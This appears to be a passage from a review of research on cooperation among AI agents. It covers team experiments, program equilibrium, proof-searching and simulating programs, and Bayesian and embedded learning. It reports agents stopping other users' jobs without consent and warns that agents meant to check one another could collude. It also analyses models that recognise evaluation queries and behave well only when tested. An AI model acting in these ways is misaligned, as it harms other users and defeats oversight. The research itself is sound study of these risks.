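| Clinic, facts in one call | Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% |
| Clinic, facts in one call | Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% |
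| Clinic, facts in one call | GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 93% |

Conflicting incentives explain some of the low scores. When the budget is too small, an agent that gives way to a more valuable job leaves its own user worse off. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run depending on the model, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the takeovers don't explain the low scores.

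Most of the evidence points to poor coordination. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents determined to get the most for their own users would at least have tried to run their jobs.

Paliskara and colleagues also gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. This raised scores at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. Advice can help agents that are willing to give way but don't know whose job should come first, though it can't change the incentives in the running game. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

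In the clinic, better instructions raised success without changing what any user stood to gain. The strongest set told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information that came through other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, compared with 84.3% and 74.2% under the coordinators. Opus 5 teams also did better in the clinic when they couldn't message each other, with 81.0% success against 69.5%. But on the computing budget, teams that couldn't send messages scored only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

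These comparisons can't fully separate the two causes, because a coordinator both sees every request and has no single user to favour. Testing a team of separate agents that all shared one goal would have helped. The experiments also assigned users to a coordinator without asking whether they would choose one. A researcher whose job the coordinator would rank last may do better with a separate agent. The mediator in the running game removes the advantage of staying out by defecting when only one agent delegates. A coordinator of a shared budget would need a similar rule for users who keep their own agents.

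## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's programs?

Contracts and mediators depend on an outside party, but software agents may not need one if their owners can show each other the code. An unconditional commitment to cooperate doesn't help B in a single round of the running game, but B's owner could submit a program that reads A's program and cooperates only if A's program will cooperate too.

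Game theorists model this as a game between the agents' owners. Each owner submits a program, and each program reads the other's code and then outputs an action for a single round. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between such programs, so neither owner gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz gave the concept its standard form in 2004, but the idea is older. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

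Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem: a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least its minmax payoff (as stated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). In the running game, these are essentially the payoffs that very patient players can sustain through threats when the game is repeated. Here the players meet only once, so δ is irrelevant. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as in the repeated game, because two programs that always defect are best replies to each other.

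### A program that cooperates only with its exact copy

Each program in Tennenholtz's proof compares the other program's text with its own. In the running example, the program cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. If one owner switches to a different program, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1.

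This approach secures cooperation only if the texts match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would have the same effect, as would reversing the order of the rule to "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two owners who both mean to cooperate can therefore end up with 1 point each unless they agree on the exact text beforehand.

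Looser text checks are easy to fool. Filan entered a tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for a string meant to signal cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament whose winner, he thought, contained the words other programs searched for but defected anyway.

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Researchers have found two main ways to build one, although Oesterheld acknowledges that the field has no formal definition of this kind of robustness.

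### A program that looks for a proof

Because code determines what a program does, one can prove statements about a program's behaviour. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues had published a version with unlimited search time.

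DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the other program will, and a sound proof system proves only true statements, so no program can exploit it. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is not obvious, because each copy must first prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% wrongly guessed that the proof searches would run out and both copies would defect.

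The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements it can prove anyway, even though its proofs are supposed to be reliable for every statement.

Let P be the statement that both copies of DUPOC cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can derive this implication from the code. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, and the copies find it.

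The regress never starts because the proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate."

1. Suppose the programs verify the sentence. They can also verify that they have done so. Together, these two facts imply that they will cooperate, so the programs have verified their own cooperation.
2. Programs of this kind cooperate once they have verified that the other will.
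3. So if the programs verify the sentence, they will cooperate. That is exactly what the sentence states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved it.
4. The programs can find this proof, so they verify the sentence and cooperate.

When the search is limited, the proof also has to fit within k characters. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case in 2019. It guarantees cooperation once k passes some threshold, but doesn't give the threshold's value.

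Searching for a proof by trying every possible string in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order, and Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of the same program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Programs that differ in their details would need a search flexible enough to adapt the proof.

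### Trusting programs can do worse than suspicious ones

The same theorem can also lead to defection. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. Yet two copies of CUPOD defect on each other, because a proof that they will defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they disclosed their inner workings to each other, they might stop cooperating.

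Another of their programs cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". Two copies of it cooperate with each other, even though each might seem to be waiting for the other, and each also cooperates with DUPOC. Cooperation doesn't require certainty either. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other does so with probability at least q, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is at least 90% when q is 0.95.

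Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled this for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. In the running game, DUPOC gets 3 points and CUPOD gets 0.

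Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines. They also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Critch and colleagues stated that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone. A proof of the quoted statement would make the program defect, so "if I cooperate" would be false and the whole statement would be true, whatever the other program does.

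Of the 78 pairings among 12 programs, counting each program against itself, nine remain undecided because they depend on an open question about how long a proof has to be to show that another program's search will fail.

DUPOC also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could earn 3 by defecting on them. Bárász and colleagues designed a variant called PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector. In a population, cooperating with unconditional cooperators could also hurt other programs, because unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit and so help constant defectors survive.

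### A program that runs the other one

A long, messy program may be hard to prove anything about, but another program can still run it. However, if A's program runs B's to see what it will do, and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by adding a small random chance of stopping. With probability ε, the program cooperates without running the other one. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result.

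When two such programs meet, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, but each run ends the chain with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, a chain lasts ten runs on average, and only about 0.5% last more than 50. The final run always cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs cooperate with certainty.

Suppose instead that B's owner submits a constant defector. A's program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise it finds that B defects and does the same. B expects

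3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is no more than the 2 points from cooperating as long as ε ≤ 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If B defects with probability d, it expects 2 − (1 − 2ε)d, which falls as d rises whenever ε is below 1/2. B's program also can't behave well only when A's program is running it as a test, because it gets the same input in a test as in the real game.

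Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player. In the running game, if δ is the chance 1 − ε that the chain continues, the condition ε ≤ 1/2 becomes δ ≥ 1/2, the familiar threshold for repeated play. If the other owner will submit either this program or a constant defector, this program is the better choice when the chance of meeting another like it is at least ε/(1 − ε). This equals (1 − δ)/δ, the formula for grim, so the risk is the same as with grim.

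However, the owners can choose ε, whereas circumstances usually fix δ. At ε = 0.01, the required chance is only about 1%. But a very small ε makes chains longer, and errors spread along them. If every run outputs the wrong action 1% of the time, each program defects in 8.5% of games at ε = 0.1 and in 34% at ε = 0.01.

The table compares the three designs, assuming that the proof searches are long enough.

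| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compares texts** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **Looks for a proof** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **Runs the other** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

Oesterheld (2022) proves that programs that search for a proof about their partner also cooperate with programs that run their partner. PrudentBot cooperates with both kinds if it tolerates the ε chance that its partner would cooperate with a program that always defects. Two owners can therefore choose quite different designs without talking first, as long as neither uses the text comparison.

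### Three or more players

When a program has two others to run, and each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, the process may never end. At ε = 0.1, the chance that it ever finishes is at most one in nine, according to a formula from Cooper and colleagues.

In some games, programs can sustain cooperation by each running just one other program. Cooper and colleagues analyse a three-player dilemma with the same balance of costs and benefits as the three-player public goods game. Each program runs one of the other two at random and copies it. Free riding then spreads to the other players, and contributing is an equilibrium if ε ≤ 1/3. This doesn't work when the punishment has to fall on a particular player, because seeing one program defect doesn't show whether it defected first or was punishing a third.

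Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses this sequence to work out how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, and it simulates how all the programs would have played in each of those rounds. Each simulation covers an earlier round than the one that started it, so the process ends, and the history shows who defected first. With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax.

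Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only one pirate tries to run off with the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The pirates can also use a lawyer to enforce a split worth 9 each, but only if two of them hire the lawyer.

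Suppose pirate 1's program defects 75% of the time. The other two programs run separate simulations with their own random numbers, so each detects the defection at most 75% of the time, and both call the lawyer at most 56% of the time. Pirate 1 then gets 10.75 pieces on average, more than it gets by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages 10.66. More elaborate programs that work purely by simulation can't sustain full cooperation here either, although they do better than the basic design in some other games. This limit doesn't apply to the running game and the public goods game, because in both, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do.

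### When agents know only part of each other's code

Agents will often have only a rough idea of what the other agent is like. Duclaux and colleagues cite games that Oesterheld and others studied in 2023, in which each program receives a single number measuring how similar the other program is to itself and uses it to choose an action.

Such a measure can be quite noisy and still support cooperation. Suppose two programs in the running game each cooperate only when their reading is "similar", and matching programs get this reading 90% of the time. Each then expects 1.9 points. If the measure mistakes a constant defector for a similar program with probability b, the defector expects 1 + 2b points, so switching to constant defection raises a program's expected score only if b is above 45%. In general, cooperation is stable in this game if "similar" comes up at least twice as often for a matching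 program as for a defector.

A program that looks similar but acts differently is a more serious problem. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, programs that don't randomise can reach only the equilibria of the ordinary game, which in the running game means mutual defection. A similarity measure is therefore useful only if it detects the change that turns a cooperator into a defector.

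They then studied a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, constant cooperators and defectors, and several that run the other program. Their prisoner's dilemma is milder than the running game, since a cooperator gives up 1 point to give the other player 3. When the programs had full access to each other's code, all 1,000 simulated populations with random starting mixes ended in full cooperation under replicator dynamics, and DUPOC survived in every one. When they added two disruptive programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DUPOC, the share of populations ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

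In the experiments on partial transparency, each program received only the probability that its opponent was each of the eight programs. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with was above a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed. Programs were easy to confuse if they behaved alike in one version of the experiments, and if they had similar code in the other. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

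| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under selection, every simulated population at or above the same thresholds reached full cooperation, and none below them did. For example, with 80% caution and information about behaviour, raising transparency from 47% to 48% changed the outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation.

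These thresholds are probably sharp partly because the library is small, so a slight change in the probabilities can flip several programs at once. The sharpness also depends on how the researchers filled in the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that more information always helps. The same result is a concern where agents are meant to check one another, because their cooperation would be collusion.

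### Neural networks are not readable code

The main objection to this approach is that people most want to apply it to agents that are neural networks. Their owners can publish the weights, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output. This seems to rule out direct proof search on a language model agent, at least with current methods. Duclaux and colleagues expect their findings on transparency to extend to frontier language models, but they tested only small programs written for the purpose.

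The simulation approach is less vulnerable to this objection, because an agent can run a network without understanding it. An agent could query its partner's model with a description of their encounter and copy the answer. But the model must not be able to tell a query from the real encounter. Suppose a defector recognises queries with probability r and cooperates whenever it recognises one. In the running game with ε = 0.1, defecting then gives a higher payoff than cooperating once r is above 4/9 (about 44%). Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them. The partner's owner could also cheat more simply, by answering queries with one model and playing with another.

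Copies of the same language model often interact, and the fragile text comparison might work for them, since a platform that hosts both agents could confirm that their model version and prompt are identical. This differs from the argument that an agent should cooperate because its copy will probably reason the same way. Belonging to the same model family is much weaker evidence that two agents will behave alike. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between generations of one family, and even two copies of the same model can behave differently if one is instructed to exploit its partner.

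The owners could also leave the final decision to a short conventional program, or wrapper, instead of the network. The wrapper would control the agent's money and release a payment only after checking that the other agent's wrapper will do the same. The network would still negotiate and plan, but only the wrapper would have to be readable. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts and prompts interpreted by a language model as applications of the theory. Prompts are easy to read but give a weaker guarantee, because the model may not follow them as the reader expects. The ordinary-language contracts that Wyse and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

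Wrappers seem the most promising of these options for payments, access to shared resources and other actions that a short program can carry out. They are less useful when cooperating means doing careful work or reporting honestly, since the wrapper would have to evaluate the network's output. The partner also needs evidence that the published wrapper is the one running and that the network can't bypass it. A trusted host could provide this evidence, but the agents would then depend on an outside party, as they do with a mediator.

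## Can agents learn to predict each other well enough to cooperate?

Agents that can't read each other's code can still watch each other play. If A learns to forecast B's moves, it can work out whether it would benefit from cooperating with B, without a contract, a mediator or a published program.

### What learning guarantees

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the main result. Each agent knows its own payoffs and sees every past move. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every strategy the other agent might be using, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each round. It always chooses the strategy that maximises its expected discounted payoff. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other agent actually uses. If both priors do, both agents' forecasts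 become accurate in the long run, and play comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds however patient the agents are.

The equilibrium may be mutual defection. Suppose again that two agents in the running game at δ = 0.8 consider only grim and constant defection, so that grim is the better choice if the probability p of a grim partner is at least 1/4. They cooperate for ever if both start with p = 1/2, and defect for ever if both start with p = 1/10. In both cases, each agent picks a strategy that the other has considered, so both priors contain a grain of truth, and each agent can predict the other perfectly after one round. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the same point about a more general class of learners, which may or may not end up cooperating, depending on their priors and on chance.

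An agent can also predict every move correctly without learning how the other agent would respond to moves it never makes. Suppose A thinks that B is probably a constant defector but might be playing suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies. As long as A defects, the two strategies produce the same moves, so A's odds never change. To find out which strategy B is using, A would have to cooperate once. That earns A 4 points instead of 5 if B is a constant defector, and 8 instead of 5 if B is a copier. The test is worth making only if A gives the copier a probability of at least 1/4. Below that, A keeps defecting and never learns whether B would have cooperated.

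Kalai and Lehrer showed that when agents in a repeated game have a complete record of play and know their own payoffs, play that results from mistakes of this kind still matches some true Nash equilibrium (here, permanent defection). The guarantee is weaker when agents see only part of what happens or have to learn their own payoffs. For that setting, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that any set of non-random strategies, however bad, can be stable as long as each agent believes that doing anything else would be a disaster and so never tries it.

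### My model of you contains your model of me

The grain of truth condition is hard to meet, even though the probability it requires can be tiny. The other agent is learning too, so its strategy depends on its beliefs about the first agent.

Suppose each agent thinks that the other is equally likely to cooperate always, defect always or play tit for tat. At δ = 0.8, the best plan is to defect in the first two rounds, then cooperate from round 3 on if the partner cooperated in round 1 and retaliated in round 2. Otherwise the agent keeps defecting, because the partner must be one that always cooperates or one that always defects. This plan earns 9.6 points on average, compared with 9 for constant defection and 8 for tit for tat. Both agents therefore adopt it, and each plays a strategy to which the other gave zero probability.

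Adding the new plan to both priors changes the best reply, and as Meulemans and colleagues explain, the new best reply may again be a strategy that the other agent's prior leaves out. A's model of B has to include B's model of A, which has to include A's model of B.

In this example the agents still end up predicting each other correctly, by luck. Both defect in round 1, each takes the other for a constant defector, and both then defect for ever. (Each had begun by giving a probability of two-thirds to a partner that would have cooperated.)

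Agents learn to predict each other less well in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. In Nachbar's 1996 draft of a well-known paper on this problem, each player believes the other will always show heads, always show tails or flip a coin every round. A sensible reply is to watch the first round and then keep making the move that beats what the other showed. If both do this, they repeat the same pair of moves from round 2 on, and one of them loses every one of those rounds while believing that the other is flipping a coin.

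Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) proved that longer lists of strategies don't help if the lists are "neutral". Roughly, a neutral list treats the two players alike, includes trivial variations of any strategy on it, and includes a non-random version of any random strategy on it. For such a list, no beliefs let an agent both learn to predict every strategy on the list and find its own best reply on the same list. This is true at any level of patience in matching pennies and many coordination games. The theorem excludes games in which a player has a dominant action, so it doesn't cover the running game. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extends the impossibility result to a wider set of conditions on beliefs.

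One of Nachbar's examples is a game like the snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. If both players follow the same non-random rule, they always make the same move, and an agent that could foresee this would do something else. So no such rule can be a best reply for an agent that can predict a partner just like itself. In this game, even the modest assumption that a player's opponent may do whatever is optimal for that player leads to a contradiction.

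Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is stronger than necessary. For play to reach an equilibrium, agents need to predict only optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, learning can succeed in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result that places no restriction on beliefs, learning rules or patience. Their players don't know each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the stakes are ice cream, milk shakes and other snacks, and each player knows only how much it likes them itself. If A's forecast leads it to show tails for certain, a good forecaster in B's place will foresee this and respond, which makes A's forecast wrong.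 Both can be right only if at least one of them intends to randomise. But a rational player randomises only when it is exactly indifferent, and if nature draws its tastes from a continuous range, the chance of exact indifference is zero. So in almost every round someone makes a bad forecast. (The same need for exact indifference made cooperation fragile between two agents with separate records.)

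These results rule out a general guarantee, but they threaten cooperation less than they may seem to. In matching pennies, acting on a definite forecast of the opponent's move gives the opponent a reason to make the other move. In the running game, an agent that expects permanent defection defects, and one that expects grim cooperates if δ is high enough, so either forecast can come true if both agents start with it. To cooperate, the agents need some reason to start by expecting grim.

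### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

One way to stop the regress is to find a class of strategies that includes the best replies of agents whose beliefs cover that class. The standard starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on simpler programs. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world with a second AIXI lies outside the first one's prior, which therefore lacks a grain of truth.

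Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this with a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?", even when the program uses that same oracle. An ordinary oracle can't answer questions about programs that use it, so those questions require a stronger oracle.

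A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking the oracle what the program itself will output and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose the program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the borderline case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

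Suppose an agent has a prior over all the environments that programs with access to the oracle can simulate. The agent can use the oracle to find its best reply, so it belongs to this class too, as do other agents like it. Each agent's prior therefore contains a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a follow-up by Wyeth and others, shows that such agents meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition and so approach a Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. They come to randomise where an equilibrium requires it, although Bayesian reasoning does not itself require this.

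If agents don't know the game, Bayesian updating alone may leave them with beliefs they never test. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that such agents approach an equilibrium if they explore enough, for instance by Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. An agent that assigns a 10% probability to its partner being cooperative will sometimes try cooperating, even when its expected payoff from doing so is lower.

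The oracle's random answers are probably why Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this solution, since the class need not include a non-random version of every strategy that relies on them. However, all the agents must consult the same oracle, so some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain is assumed from the start. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call their solution "purely theoretical", though they prove that computable approximations exist. The 2025 follow-up gives strategies that are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, though it may never be possible to tell that it has.

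### Agents that predict their own actions

All these agents treat their own choices as outside the world they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their "embedded" agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour along with everyone else's. Such an agent's own actions give it evidence about which universe it is in, just as a partner's moves do.

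This matters when the agent thinks others may resemble it. It may suspect that another agent runs on the same underlying model, or that the two arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. In either case, its own move is evidence about the other agent's move, although one doesn't cause the other. If an agent's beliefs contain no such link, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and Kalai and Lehrer's result applies to it unchanged.

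To choose an action, an embedded agent considers what it would expect to observe given that it had taken that action. Suppose that A and B meet once in the running game. A thinks that B is an exact copy, certain to make the same move, with probability r. Otherwise B cooperates with probability q, whatever A does. A then expects

2r + 2(1 − r)q

if it cooperates, and

r + (1 − r)(1 + 2q)

if it defects. The difference is 2r − 1, so A cooperates when it thinks that B is more likely than not to be a copy. The value of q makes no difference. Cooperating costs A 1 point, as always, but it raises A's estimate of the chance that B cooperates by r, and B's cooperation is worth 2. In a donation game where an agent pays 1 to give 5, a 20% chance of facing a copy would be enough.

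Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best response given its beliefs, including beliefs about how other agents' choices correlate with its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents must also agree on how to judge actions that none of them takes. They share one probability distribution over the universes the situation allows, and use it to infer what the others would be doing if one of them acted differently. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the others' behaviour would stay the same.

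Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that parallels Kalai and Lehrer's. In an infinitely repeated game with a full record, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any possible history. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, play approaches an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes to supply the grain of truth. They also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that can make forecasts about programs that consult it.

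They illustrate the theorem with two identical agents that play the running game repeatedly but care only about the current round, so threats of punishment can't affect them. The agents don't know they are identical. Suppose each starts out believing there is a 10% chance that its partner is a copy. If the partner isn't a copy, it follows an independent strategy, which has a 5% chance of being constant defection and otherwise looks like a series of coin flips. At first both agents defect. But they keep making the same move, which a copy would certainly do and an unrelated agent probably would not. After four rounds the probability of a copy is just over one half, and from the fifth round on both cooperate. If they had started below about 4.8%, they would have defected forever, because they could never have ruled out that both were constant defectors.

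The starting probability therefore determines the outcome, as it did with grim. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this probability should be high, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents, and simpler explanations should be preferred. This seems reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about its partner. But an agent on a real platform would usually know something, such as which company built its partner, and it should give that evidence far more weight than description length.

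### Should an agent cooperate with its copy?

In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis discussed the case of r = 1, a single round against a known exact copy. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about it.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The agents choose separately, so nothing A does can change B's move, and A gets 1 point more by defecting, whatever B does. This is the ordinary dominance argument, and it still applies when B is a copy of A. If A is going to cooperate, so is B, and A would have earned 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Causal theorists accept that cooperating would be good news about B, but deny that good news is a reason to act when the action doesn't improve the outcome.

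Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. A is sure to get 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the theory recommends cooperating. The two moves have no chance of differing, so the theory gives no weight to the 3 points that tempt a causal reasoner to defect.

Evidential theorists can point out that copies of an evidential agent get 2 each, while copies of a causal agent get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that the evidential agents were lucky in their partners. A causal agent facing a defecting copy would have got 0 by cooperating, so it did as well as it could in its situation.

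A familiar objection to the evidential theory uses a medical example. Suppose that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. Learning that one smokes would be bad news, but quitting wouldn't remove the gene, so it seems foolish to quit just to avoid the bad news. Evidential theorists often answer that a person who feels the craving already has this evidence, so the choice adds none. But the same answer may weaken the evidential case for cooperating with an imperfect copy, because an agent that already knows how its own deliberation is likely to turn out may learn little about the copy from its final choice.

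Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential theory because it allows cooperation in cases where the causal theory rules it out, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate what usually occurs together and do not easily represent interventions. These reasons show that the theory would be useful if agents followed it and convenient to build. They do not show that an agent that cooperates with its copy has reasoned correctly, though the researchers also cite Arif Ahmed's examples in which causal agents make plans that they later abandon.

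The disagreement is about what one copy's defection would indicate about the other's. If two copies always cooperate, defection has probability zero, so the evidence it would provide is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by assuming a small probability of defection and letting that probability shrink to zero. If they assume that both copies defect together, cooperation is the best response, but if they assumed that each copy defected independently, defection would be. No observation can settle which assumption is right, because neither copy defects in this equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an embedded equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one, so the concept allows copies to cooperate but doesn't require it.

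A developer that chooses one program for both agents should make them cooperate with each other, even by the causal theory, because its choice causes both moves. The dispute is about what each agent should do once it is deciding for itself. That situation also differs from the case of two programs that read each other's code, where changing one program causes the other to act differently.

### Two different reasons to cooperate

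An agent that has learned to predict its partner may cooperate because it expects to be punished for defecting, or because it takes its own choice as a sign of what the partner will choose. These two kinds of cooperation depend on different beliefs, even though their thresholds look alike in the running game: δ must be at least 1/2 for the first, and r must be above 1/2 for the second.

Cooperation that depends on punishment works between agents with nothing in common if they are likely to meet again and can see what happened. It breaks down when both know which round is last. Cooperation that depends on similarity survives in a last round or a single meeting, but disappears when the partner is clearly a different kind of agent. An experimenter could therefore tell the two kinds of cooperation apart by varying the continuation probability and the partner's identity separately. Last-round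 cooperation alone isn't enough to show that similarity is the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of Affonso's experiment, but its partners were fixed programs, so similarity could explain this only if the model had mistaken what it was playing against.

If A cooperates because it mistakes B for a copy of itself, and B defects, A gets 0. Repeated play limits the damage, because after one mismatch A knows that B is not an exact copy and goes back to defecting. An agent that imitates A until A starts to cooperate can therefore exploit it only once. With a new partner every round, A has no such history and must rely on its prior or on outside evidence about who the partner is.

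Agents can also cooperate for mistaken reasons. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that believes its environment copies its moves. It cooperates with its twin under the same conditions as the embedded agent, so an observer who saw only their moves couldn't tell the two agents apart. But it does so because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes its twin's.

### How far trained models are from these agents

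Copies of a language model aren't exact copies in the theory's sense, because they usually pick each word partly at random, so two instances with the same prompt can make different moves. Suppose a model knows that it and its twin have the same probability of cooperating, but thinks that probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If it cooperates, it should expect its twin to cooperate with probability 82%, and if it defects, 18%. The gap of 64 percentage points is worth 1.28 points in the running game, more than the 1 point it gives up by cooperating, so an evidential agent cooperates. If the two possible probabilities are instead 80% and 20%, the gap is only 36 percentage points and the agent defects. It also defects if it knows the probability exactly, because it then learns nothing about its twin from its own move. A model that learned its own habits from a long record could therefore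 lose its reason to cooperate with its twin.

The guarantees also concern the very long run. An embedded agent's total prediction error over all time is at most the number of bits needed to specify the true universe under the agent's prior. Meulemans and colleagues describe convergence as very fast because of bounds like this, and it is very fast for universes with short descriptions. But a universe that contains a large neural network may take billions of bits to describe. Each agent makes only a thousand moves in a thousand rounds of the running game, so the bound then allows an agent to be wrong in every round.

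Language models do resemble embedded agents in one respect. They learn to predict sequences in which actions and observations alternate, so the same network that forecasts a partner's reply can forecast its own next move. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning, which Meulemans and colleagues criticise as learning from an outdated past, because the partners are changing too. (A training method inspired by their theory tries to keep prediction at the centre.)

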